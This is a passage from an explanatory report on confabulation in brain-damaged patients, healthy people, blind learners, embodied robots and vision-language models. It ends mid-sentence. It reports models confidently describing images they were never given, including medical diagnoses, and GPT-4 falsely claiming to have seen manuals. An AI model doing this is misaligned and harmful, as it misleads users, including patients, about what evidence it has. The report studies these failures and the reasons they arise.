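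### Confabulation after brain damage

More than a century ago, doctors described hospital patients who insisted that they had to organise a funeral or return to military duty. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) gives two recent examples. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, believed she was working there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with an inflamed brain searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Both women knew words such as "patient" and "court" from long experience, and both could see the hospital around them.

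Korsakoff first described this condition in malnourished people with alcoholism and people with head injuries. Patients have severe memory loss, are confused about time and place, and act on false beliefs that mostly come from old habits. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* notes that confabulating patients feel sure they are right and strongly resist being told the truth.

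Some patients confabulate about their own bodies. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, a person may be unable to move their left arm but deny that it is paralysed. Asked to raise it, they may say they just did, or that the arm is tired. The evidence against them is visible and concerns the body through which they learned to speak. Harnad says in *What Xenophanes told Xenocrates* that nobody knows the mechanism behind this kind of denial.

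In a well-known experiment from the 1970s, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech and right hand, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controlled his left hand. The patient then chose from a set of pictures, picking a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow, so the only answer its evidence supported was "I don't know why I chose the shovel".

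*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites several studies as evidence that people with brain damage don't invent something whenever they lack an answer. Confabulating patients do not usually make up an answer to "Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?" or "What did you do on March 13, 1985?", questions to which healthy people also reply that they don't know. Schnider accepts that a wish to fill gaps may explain some false answers in conversation, but found no link between gap-filling and the more severe condition of the psychiatrist and the lawyer.

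These questions resemble the one about Adam Kalai's birthday. So people with badly damaged memories can still abstain on a kind of question that language models have often answered with a guess. This is some of the better clinical evidence for embodied learning, but the cause is unclear because the patients had also spent years in schools and conversations where other people corrected them.

### A signal that an expectation has failed

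The psychiatrist expected to find her patients and never did, yet she went on looking for them. Schnider thinks her brain failed to register that the expected outcome had not occurred. In his account, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, acts as a "reality filter". When a memory comes to mind that doesn't apply to the present, the region signals this within a fraction of a second. Without the signal, someone who remembers going to work feels that she has to go today.

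Schnider's group tests the filter with a long series of pictures. In the first run, people say whether each picture has already appeared. If a picture of a ship comes up twice, they should answer "no" the first time and "yes" the second, which they can do by noticing whether it looks familiar. In the second run, the same pictures return, and people say whether each has already appeared in this run. Every picture now looks familiar, so when the ship first comes up, they have to sense that their memory of it belongs to the earlier run.

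Healthy people make very few mistakes in the second run, and patients who have memory loss but do not confabulate do about as well as in the first. But patients who confuse reality increasingly answer "yes" to pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. Patients who made more of these errors tended to be more confused about the time, the place and their own situation. As individual patients recovered on the task, they also stopped confabulating.

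Recordings of healthy people's brain activity suggest that the filter works very early. The pictures that confabulating patients get wrong produced a distinctive response after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while the activity associated with recognising a picture came at 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the brain sorts a memory as current or not before the person recognises it, this could explain why patients feel so certain.

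Schnider traces the filter to an older ability called extinction, which lets an animal stop responding to something that no longer brings a reward. Monkeys with damage to the corresponding region have particular trouble with this, and many neurons there fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. To test for the same problem in people, his group asked patients with memory loss to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the correct face as well as the others did, but had more difficulty switching when the target moved to the other face, much like a robot that looks at an empty shelf and still expects a mug there.

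If Schnider is right, a working correction signal protects people from this kind of confabulation. The psychiatrist still remembered what she had learned about hospitals from a lifetime of embodied experience, but she could no longer tell that some of it was out of date.

A defender of embodied learning can accept this. The argument from acting was that a learner keeps testing its expectations, and a patient whose brain does not register the results no longer does this. Most people with healthy brains do not try to go to jobs they retired from years ago. But on this reply, protection against confabulation depends on whether speakers are still correcting their expectations rather than on how they first learned words.

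The signal may not require a reward or punishment. Schnider reports that the region also responds when people monitor neutral events, which is evidence against the idea that a learner must have something at stake. But when an expected reward failed to arrive, the region responded only if people needed to change their behaviour. A false statement about a stranger's birthday rarely requires the speaker to do anything differently, so it might not trigger the signal.

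#### Disputes over the account

Schnider acknowledged in 2013 that reality filtering was not yet an accepted brain function, and most of the supporting experiments come from his own group. His group compared patients with similarly severe memory loss, whereas studies that selected patients with a single cause of brain damage suggest that the picture task may not predict confusion about reality very well. Damage to the region does not reliably predict it either, since only a minority of people with the typical injury develop the lasting condition, and nearly all of them eventually recover.

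Other researchers attribute confabulation to a failure to check the content of memories, a distorted sense of time or a general problem with planning and control. Gilboa and colleagues, for example, found confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's task and one that required them to tell very similar items apart. Schnider replies that the two tasks produce different brain responses and that some patients may have both problems. He also limits his account to people who act on their confabulations. False answers in conversation are the most commonly reported form of confabulation, but only a fairly small proportion of people who give them fail his task.

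Another theory is that patients confabulate because they lose track of where their memories came from. Schnider argues that tests of memory for sources, which require conscious effort, have not separated patients who confabulate from those who don't. This matters for the proposal that an embodied learner could store a time and place with every observation, because such a record would help only if the learner consulted it before speaking.

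### Healthy people and the reasons for their choices

People without brain damage confabulate too, especially about why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only twelve percent chose the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost all denied that it had affected them. But nobody could tell which individual shoppers it had influenced.

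Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect confabulation in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times with each participant, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

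Participants noticed the swap straight away in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Counting later reports raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some of these explanations were certainly false, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said they chose the woman in the swapped photograph for her dark hair. A few people described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Many explanations were general enough to fit either face. Missed swaps were therefore more common than demonstrable confabulations.

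Taste and smell offer little more protection. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a version of the experiment with jam and tea in which people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These people had healthy brains, had chosen only moments earlier and had the evidence in their hands or mouths, but they evidently did not compare it with what they had chosen. Johansson and colleagues point out that people rarely need to do this in everyday life, since someone who reaches for a bottle of beer very seldom ends up with a glass of milk.

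A defender of embodiment could reply that people cannot inspect their own reasons as they can physical objects, and seldom find out when they misstate them. This is fair, but it implies that people are reliable only on subjects where they find out about their mistakes, and having a body does not give them that feedback on every subject they can talk about.

### How closely models resemble confabulating people

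These cases also test how well the word "confabulation" fits language models. In his conversation with the chatbot Claude, Harnad objects to basing the comparison on memory loss and prefers Capgras syndrome, in which patients misidentify people they know. The misidentification is explained there as a way of making sense of a strange experience. For example, a husband whose wife's face no longer feels familiar concludes that she must be an impostor. On this view, a language model resembles the husband because it also produces a coherent but false account.

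Confabulating patients and chatbots differ, however, in how they respond to objections. Harnad observes that patients may defend their stories, sometimes violently, while a chatbot's training makes it admit the error at once and apologise. But a model that gives way to every objection will also abandon true statements.

Different model errors resemble different human cases. A model that invents a birthday is most like Gazzaniga's patient, who spoke fluently without access to the relevant information. A robot that looks at an empty shelf and still reports a mug is more like the psychiatrist, whose habits outweighed what was in front of her. These are similarities in behaviour, and none of the experiments on people shows that a language model has a counterpart to the reality filter or to the connection the surgeons cut.

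### What people blind from birth know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" but might take the word to describe their texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour.

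The table shows how closely each person's groups matched those of the sighted participants on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how concisely and consistently sighted people described their groups. Higher numbers mean a feature is easier to put into words.

| Feature | Match for a blind person | Match for a sighted person | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
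| Skin texture | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people's knowledge of what animals look like differed most from sighted people's on colour and least on shape, even though sighted people described colour most easily. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but knowing that a polar bear is a mammal is not enough to work out that it is white.

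The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, as one might expect of land mammals, while nearly all sighted participants said that both have skin. For sharks, 55% of blind participants said "scales" and 75% of sighted participants said "skin". Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference was a better guide than sight in this case. The wrong answers about hippos are not confabulations in the sense used here, because the participants had a reasonable basis for them and had to choose between scales, feathers, skin and fur.

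A later study by Kim and others found a similar pattern for the colours of objects. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that half of the 20 blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all of the 19 sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The two groups also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem used for power.

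The results resemble Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts. Blind people could work out that stop signs need a consistent colour, but they have to be told the colour of a banana, which is closer to an arbitrary fact. They do learn such facts if they hear them often enough. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues note in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow.

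However, everyday speech may not be a reliable source of facts about colour. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argue that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This may be because people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues cite evidence that this habit misleads some smaller language models, which may associate bananas with green.

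People without the relevant facts can still produce convincing explanations. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes how almost all sighted participants in Kim's later study said that polar bears are white for camouflage, while some blind participants said that they are black to absorb heat. The second explanation is plausible and partly right, since polar bears have black skin under their white fur, but it starts from a false belief about how the bears look, and a good theory of why animals have colours could not correct that belief.

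### What remains when one sense is missing

These findings count against the claim that a speaker must perceive a property to know much about it. They don't show that a speaker needs no body, because people who are blind from birth still touch, hear and move as they learn language from others. In *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked blind and sighted people to represent words with silent gestures. Blind participants used relatively fewer gestures for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but not for objects that people can handle, which suggests that touch and movement supply much of what vision would.

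*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging study suggesting that blind people ground colour words in language rather than in their other senses. When people judged how similar colours were, activity in a visual area reflected the similarity in sighted participants, while activity in language-related areas did so in blind participants. This differs from Locke's example of a blind man who understood scarlet through hearing, as something like the sound of a trumpet.

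Hauptman and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. They asked GPT-4, 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Half of the objects, such as a book of fairy tales, benefit from being colourful, and the other half, such as an instruction manual, do not. The average correlation between a person's estimates and those of a sighted reference group was 0.59 for blind people and 0.72 for sighted people. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. Text evidently contains much of the relevant information, though the researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 reasoned about the objects' purpose or relied on memory.

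The explanations differ in a way that matters more for confabulation. A blind participant reasoned that an instruction manual would need a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. Its estimate may have been reasonable, but it misstated where the estimate came from. Sighted people often write this way, and a model that imitates them can pick up their claims to have seen things along with the facts.

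This is only one example, from a model released in 2023. The initial refusals in Xu and colleagues' study suggest that developers can train models not to make such claims. Still, blind children can learn very early which things they cannot observe. Hauptman and colleagues recall a 1985 study of Kelli, a blind four-year-old who already knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes.

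## How much language embodied learners have acquired

People differ from language models in so many ways that it is hard to isolate what their bodies contribute. With a robot, researchers can control what it senses, what it hears and how it learns. A robot that had learned fluent language only through a body would be the most direct test of the argument for embodied learning. Several research groups have trained machines that learn words from what they see or do, but none of these machines has learned much language yet.

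### A robot with seventeen words

OIST's virtual robot is the most developed recent example. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) describes how it learns to carry out spoken commands. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026.

The robot resembles a small truck crane. Its camera produces an image of only 16 × 16 pixels, and it has 16 touch sensors. Its vocabulary has 17 items:

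- six verbs ("watch", "be near", "touch the top", "push forward", "push left" and "push right")
- six colours (red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow)
- five nouns ("pillar", "pole", "dumbbell", "cone" and "hourglass").

Each command combines one of each, as in "push left blue dumbbell", which makes 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 possible sentences.

At the start of a trial, two objects appear at random positions, and one of them always matches the command. The robot has 30 steps to carry out the command and earns a reward if it succeeds. A feedback voice names any of the 180 actions that the robot completes, even if it is not the one commanded. If the robot is told to watch the red pillar but pushes the green cone forward, it hears "push forward green cone". The robot can therefore learn a true sentence about what it has just done even when it fails the trial.

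One part of the robot's neural network predicts what the robot will sense next, including what both voices will say. Training improves these predictions by lowering free energy. Another part chooses movements, and earns rewards for completing the command, for moving unpredictably and for curiosity. The curiosity reward increases with how much a new sensation changes the robot's internal estimate of its situation. The robot therefore seeks out events it cannot yet predict, while the rest of its training teaches it to predict them. OIST reports that robots midway through training kept knocking objects over, although no command required it.

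Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots on 60 of the sentences, for 60,000 trials each, and tested them on the other 120. A robot might have practised "push left red cone" and "watch blue cone", but never "push left blue cone". The robots succeeded on 85.1% of these new commands. Robots without the curiosity reward succeeded on 41%, but reached 80.8% after twice as many trials, so curiosity sped up learning but wasn't essential to it. A third group had a curiosity reward for sight, touch and joint movement but not for the feedback voice. It scored between the other two groups, which suggests that seeking out unexpected words helped too.

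In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that a robot earned the reward for "watch magenta pillar" by going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots at first improved on these exceptions, then got worse as they learned the general pattern, and then recovered. Children follow a similar course when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. By the end, the robots succeeded on 51% of the exceptions on average, with individual robots ranging from 5% to 90%. In the middle of training, the general pattern overrode what the robots had learned about the two swapped commands, much as a language prior can override camera input. Learning through a body did not prevent this, although continued feedback allowed some robots to correct it.

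### Acting on predictions alone

Tinker and colleagues also tested what the robot does when it cannot correct its predictions. They gave it real sensations only at the first step of a trial. After that, it processed its own predictions as if they were real sensations.

In their example, the robot was told to touch the top of the yellow pillar. At the end of its training, it predicted mostly accurately what it would have seen and completed the command. Halfway through training, it predicted poorly, wandered about and looked at an object that did not exist. The researchers liken this way of running the robot to a dream or a hallucination.

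The half-trained robot had learned all its words by acting, but it still invented an object. In an ordinary trial, the next camera image would have contradicted the invention. Without new images, each prediction was based on the one before it, so mistakes could build up. For example, if a robot had a 2% chance of losing track of the pillar at each step, it would have a 45% chance of losing it within 30 steps. Mistakes can build up in a similar way when a text-trained model continues from its own false sentence.

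The fully trained robot shows that a learner with good enough predictions can also be right without correction. But it had seen the arena at the start, and the pillar did not move. If someone had removed the pillar after the first step, the robot could not have noticed. Tinker and colleagues illustrate the test with one scenario and do not report how often robots at either stage pursue objects that are not there.

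### A robot arm and DeepMind's simulated rooms

In an earlier OIST study, *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues recorded a physical robot arm moving coloured blocks and paired each recording with a sentence such as "put green on blue". Five colours and eight verb phrases gave 40 sentences. After training on 24 of them, the model produced a correct plan for about 75% of the rest. It did poorly after training on only 16. When it failed, it usually confused two colours or two actions.

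These scores come from simulated plans. The researchers compared the model's predicted images and joint angles with recordings of the real arm, but did not let the model control the arm. They warn that a one-pixel error could put the gripper several centimetres off target.

The same model can also produce a sentence describing a movement it observes. It did this slightly less accurately than it planned movements, perhaps because the real video was noisy. This is one of the few cases in which a learner of this kind describes something instead of following a command.

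The AI company DeepMind had trained agents in simulated rooms several years earlier. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues rewarded an agent for finding the objects that written instructions described. It learned to follow new combinations of familiar words, and it learned new words faster as its vocabulary grew. The agent that learned "This is a dax" followed in 2020. A year later, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained an agent on recordings of people playing together in a virtual house. The agent could follow instructions and answer questions about the house, and it interacted successfully with cooperative people 75% of the time. These agents mostly learned to handle requests about objects in the rooms around them.

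Amin and Rayz describe Gato, a later DeepMind system that could output both text and robot actions. Its developers tested its language only informally and reported that it was poor.

### Words from a child's point of view

Other researchers record what a child sees and hears, and train a model on the recordings. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contained 37,500 utterances, totaling about 225,000 words, and covered about 1% of the child's waking hours.

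Their model turns each video frame and each transcribed utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word becomes associated with how balls look. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and had it choose the matching picture from four. Random choices would be right 25% of the time.

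The model chose the correct frame from the child's video 61.6% of the time in a test of 22 concepts. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched frames, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7% on the same test. But on new photographs of 64 kinds of objects against a white background, the model trained on the child's video scored 34.7%, compared with 99.4% for CLIP.

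One of the model's mistakes shows how experience can teach the wrong meaning. The child's family mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing with sand, so the model learned to associate "hand" with sand.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake repeated the work with recordings from three children, using automatic transcription to increase the training data sevenfold. The models learned words from each child's recordings, though their accuracy varied. Later projects changed how the models learn. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model that tracks objects across neighbouring frames and does modestly better on new images. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses another difference from children, who experience each moment once, while the earlier models went through the same recordings many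 times.

The largest study so far is *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026). They used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children and tested their models on photographs of 60 common objects. The best model scored 81.6%, but it used a vision network already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose vision networks were trained only on the children's video scored far lower, though still above chance. The choice of vision network affected scores even when the test pictures came from the children's video instead of the internet.

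Frank and colleagues also found that in only about 10% of the pairs of frames and utterances was the utterance about something visible in the frame, though a comparison with human judgements suggests the figure may be nearer 16%. A model trained on just those pairs scored 88.8%, better than one trained on all the pairs. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that speech and images match much less closely in infants' video than in the datasets developers normally use, or even in instructional videos.

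Children hear language while they can see the world around them, but most of what they hear does not name anything in view at that moment, which complicates the contrast between embodied experience and text. A child who hears "Grandma is coming tomorrow" has to rely on someone else's word, just as a reader does. Embodied learners therefore also have to learn which sentences they can check by looking.

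### How the input compares

The table compares these learners with a child and a language model, Llama 3, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Tinker and colleagues mention only "billions of training tokens", which greatly understates what recent models receive.

| Learner | Language input | What it learned or was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (Tinker and colleagues) | 60 different commands over 60,000 trials | 17 words and phrases | 85% of new commands |
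| Arm model (Vijayaraghavan and colleagues) | 24 different sentences | 13 words and phrases | About 75% of new sentences |
| One child's view (Vong and colleagues) | 225,000 words | 22 familiar concepts; 64 in new photographs | 62%; 35% (chance is 25%) |
| 48 children's view (Frank and colleagues) | About 1.7 million utterances | 60 objects | 82% (chance is 25%) |
| Child | 2 to 7 million words a year | Everyday language | About 300 words understood at 18 to 24 months |
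| Llama 3 | More than 15 trillion tokens | Text on almost any subject | Fluent answers and essays |

Even a child who hears 7 million words a year would need more than a million years to hear as much language as Llama 3 was trained on. People evidently become fluent with far less, which is a good reason to study how children learn, but this gap does not show that the difference comes from having a body. Children also have brains shaped by evolution and adults who adjust their speech to them.

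The robot was given only 60 different sentences, but it practised each about 1,000 times. These 60,000 commands contained about 180,000 words, counting phrases such as "touch the top" as one word. A child might hear that many words in nine days to about a month. The robot used them to learn 17 items, so it heard each one at least 10,000 times. Vong and colleagues estimate that their model could learn many early words from ten to a hundred natural examples, but the robot had a harder task because it also had to learn to see, steer and push. Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that its learning is slow.

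Children also learn words at a different pace from the models. Frank and colleagues estimated how their models' scores would rise with years of experience, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year and 697 utterances an hour. One-year-olds knew few of the test words, although they had already had more hours of experience than the models. During their second year, children's knowledge grew much faster than the models' did with more data. Frank and colleagues conclude that "grounding alone does not lead to this acceleration", and suggest that better memory, attention and understanding of other people may contribute. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%.

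### Why their confabulation is hard to measure

None of these scores measures how often a learner makes false statements. OIST's robot failed on about 15% of new commands, but pushing the wrong cone is not a false statement. The child-view models choose from four pictures, one of which is always right. They cannot answer "none of these" or "I don't know", so a wrong choice could reflect a wrong idea of the word's meaning, poor vision or a guess.

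The arm model produces sentences only about a movement it is observing. If it outputs "move red left" for a recording of a green block, it has misperceived the block, not confabulated. It also has to describe every movement, because its training includes no sentence for expressing uncertainty. DeepMind's 2021 agent came closer to ordinary conversation because it answered people's questions, but its overall success rate does not show which of its failures were confabulations.

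These learners also have little reason to doubt what they hear. The feedback voice never misreports what the robot has done, and no command mentions an object that is missing from the arena. Even the two swapped commands followed a consistent rule, so they were more like idioms than lies. The children's recordings are less controlled, but *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes the speech in one of the main collections as mostly simple instructions and descriptions from caregivers. The models trained on it learn to match words with images and do not judge whether a statement is true. Nobody knows how any of these learners would respond to a speaker who was sometimes wrong, or how they would answer a question about a stranger's birthday.

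Low rates of confabulation would therefore be uninformative, because a machine that makes no statements can't make false ones. If the argument for embodied learning is right, an embodied learner will confabulate less than a text-trained model even when it has enough language to make things up and an opportunity to do so.

Researchers could give OIST's robot such an opportunity with only small changes. The robot already predicts what the feedback voice will say, so they could treat that prediction as its answer to "What did you just do?" They could switch off its camera and touch sensors partway through a trial and count how often it named an action it had not completed. They could also add "I don't know" to its vocabulary to test whether it could learn to recognise when it lacked evidence. To find out whether the body made a difference, they would need to train a second model on the same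 sentences, without the robot's sensations and movements, and test it on the same trials. Even then, they could infer little about how a model would handle court cases or citations from an experiment with only 17 words.

### Whether language would grow quickly with scale

Defenders of embodied learning can reply that these are early experiments and that their small vocabularies could grow. In OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, Vijayaraghavan says that the arm model needs much less training data and computing power than a language model to recombine words, but concedes that it makes more mistakes, which Vijayaraghavan considers similar to human ones. According to the article, the two kinds of system serve different purposes, so comparing their effectiveness would not be meaningful. Lake, senior author on the single-child study, similarly told Scientific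 American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise.

The strongest evidence for rapid growth comes from versions of OIST's robot with smaller vocabularies. Tinker and colleagues trained each version on about a third of the possible sentences. All three learned their trained commands almost perfectly, but they differed greatly in how well they followed new ones.

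| Words | Possible sentences | Trained sentences | Trained sentences per word | Success on new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 48 | 16 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 13 | 75 | 25 | 1.9 | About 50% |
| 17 | 180 | 60 | 3.5 | 85% |

The paper's discussion and OIST both put the lowest figure near 25%. The robots with more words did better on new commands even though they practised each trained command less often. Sixty thousand trials allow about 3,750 attempts at each of 16 commands, but only 1,000 at each of 60. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also found that their arm model generalised better when it had more colours and actions to combine. They think meeting a word in many combinations helps a learner separate its meaning from the rest of the sentence.

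Both OIST teams hope that the number of examples a learner needs will grow with the number of words it learns rather than the number of possible combinations. With 100 verbs, 100 adjectives and 100 nouns, there are a million possible sentences. Training on a third of them would take more than 333,000 sentences, whereas 3.5 sentences for each of the 300 words would be about 1,050.

The experiments do not yet establish this. Tinker and colleagues kept the trained share at a third, which also gave the robots with larger vocabularies more than twice as many sentences per word. The improvement could come from the extra sentences, the larger vocabulary or both. A clearer test would add words without changing the number of sentences per word. Tinker and colleagues say the idea has become more plausible but needs testing on a much larger scale.

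Recombining known words is also only one part of learning a language. A robot that can follow "push left blue cone" without practising it still has to learn "cone" from experience. All its commands have the same form, with no questions, negation or past tense, so it could not express "There was no red mug there yesterday". A learner might learn many such sentences from descriptions once it had a large enough starting vocabulary. But even the smallest dictionary discussed earlier required 373 words, more than 20 times as many as the robot has. The robot cannot ask what a word means either. Tinker and colleagues want future versions to request guidance and clarification, which would at least give a robot a way to express uncertainty.

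### Where capable robots get their language

Robots that can already hold a conversation or follow a wide range of instructions mostly learned their language from sources other than embodied experience. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) explain in *LAP* that vision-language-action models typically start from models already trained on internet-scale data. According to Amin and Rayz, the practical reason is that data from a robot's own point of view is scarce and expensive, and learning language from it also requires somebody to describe what is happening.

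LAP-3B, for example, starts from PaliGemma-3B, an existing vision-language model. Zha and colleagues convert recordings of robot arms into short descriptions such as "move forward 3cm" and train the vision-language model to predict them from camera images and an instruction. A smaller network learns to produce the precise movements. On robot arms it had not trained with, LAP-3B had an average success rate of more than 50%, about twice that of the best earlier models.

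The descriptions resemble OIST's feedback voice, since they give the model true sentences about what a robot did. But the model learns them from recordings of past movements, after it has acquired most of its language elsewhere. Zha and colleagues also prevent the network that controls movement from changing the vision-language model during training, because learning to control a particular robot can damage the model's general knowledge. The argument for embodied learning assumes that experience of acting will correct what a learner says, but this method limits how far motor training can alter the part of the system that handles language.

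Amin and Rayz report that PaLM-E, a language model that Google researchers trained further on robot tasks, lost some of its general language ability, especially in its smaller versions. The developers of two other systems, CogLoop and EmbodiedGPT, kept the language model fixed during training, so the robot's experience could not change it. Amin and Rayz add that researchers usually test whether such robots complete their tasks and seldom test whether their language has improved. They propose that embodied training should improve a model's language ability, and that researchers should test this directly.

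Google DeepMind also uses its language model, Gemini, in its own agents. SIMA 2, introduced in 2025, uses it to act in video games, and Gemini Robotics 2, presented in July 2026, puts it into several kinds of robot. Rogers (2026), in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid's whole body, and that robots running it can fetch snacks on request, change lightbulbs and tie knots. Like the humanoid connected to GPT Astra, these robots get their fluency from a model's earlier training, so their false statements cannot show how a fluent speaker would behave if it had learned its words by acting.

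## Language models given cameras and bodies

Researchers can still use robots that get their fluency from a text-trained model to test the weaker claim that such a model makes up less once it can see and act. If the model invented the red mug only because it had no view of the kitchen, a camera should solve the problem.

### Counting objects that are not there

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that are not in a picture, which researchers call object hallucination. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot planning, describes two common ways to measure it.

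The first, CHAIR, is the share of the objects mentioned by a model that are not in the picture. If a model says a photograph of a kitchen shows a sink, a shelf, a kettle and a red mug, and there is no mug, its score is 25%. The score depends on the length of the description. If the model also mentioned eight objects that were in the picture, its score would fall to about 8%, although it would have made the same false statement.

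The second, POPE, uses yes/no questions about absent objects and counts how often the answer is "yes". A long description does not improve this score, but the questions cover only the objects a researcher thought of.

Neither score shows why the model mentioned a mug. It may have misperceived a red bowl, or a language prior may have outweighed the picture. One way to tell these apart is to ask again without the picture. If the model still describes a red mug, the picture was probably not the reason for its first answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison but treats the result only as a proxy, because an answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the model relied on the image.

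### Descriptions of missing images

Models have a larger problem when they are given no image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to leading models without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, should have pointed out that the image was missing, but they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those developers often use in evaluations, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. Some newer models did worse than their older versions.

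Asadi and colleagues call such a description a "mirage". They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real image or essay, because in a mirage the model also invents the image. Both are confabulations by this report's definition. A mirage can lead to the right answer. If most questions about fractures in chest X-rays concern ribs, "a rib fracture" may well be correct, but the statement that the X-ray shows one is still false because there is no X-ray.

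The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model might diagnose skin cancer without mentioning that it had no photograph.

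Ordinary tests of vision can miss this failure. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six widely used sets of questions about images or videos, and the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the visual material. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It learned which answers tend to go with which questions, and on new questions from the same benchmark it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

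One result suggests that the models can handle a missing image more sensibly. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it reasoned from the wording of the question instead of describing a picture, but its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Scoring by accuracy would therefore favour a model that describes an image it was never given, much as right-or-wrong marking favours guessing over "I don't know".

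Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found similar failures when a picture was present but useless. They tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples, some with blank or unrelated images. The models gave answers without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. A robot with its camera pointed at the wrong shelf would be in the same position. The model has to recognize whether a picture is relevant to the question before the picture can correct a language prior.

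### Why training tolerates this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to how these models learn. In training, a model receives an image and a question, and a quantity called the loss falls as it gives the correct answer a higher probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images entirely. The difference between their losses is:

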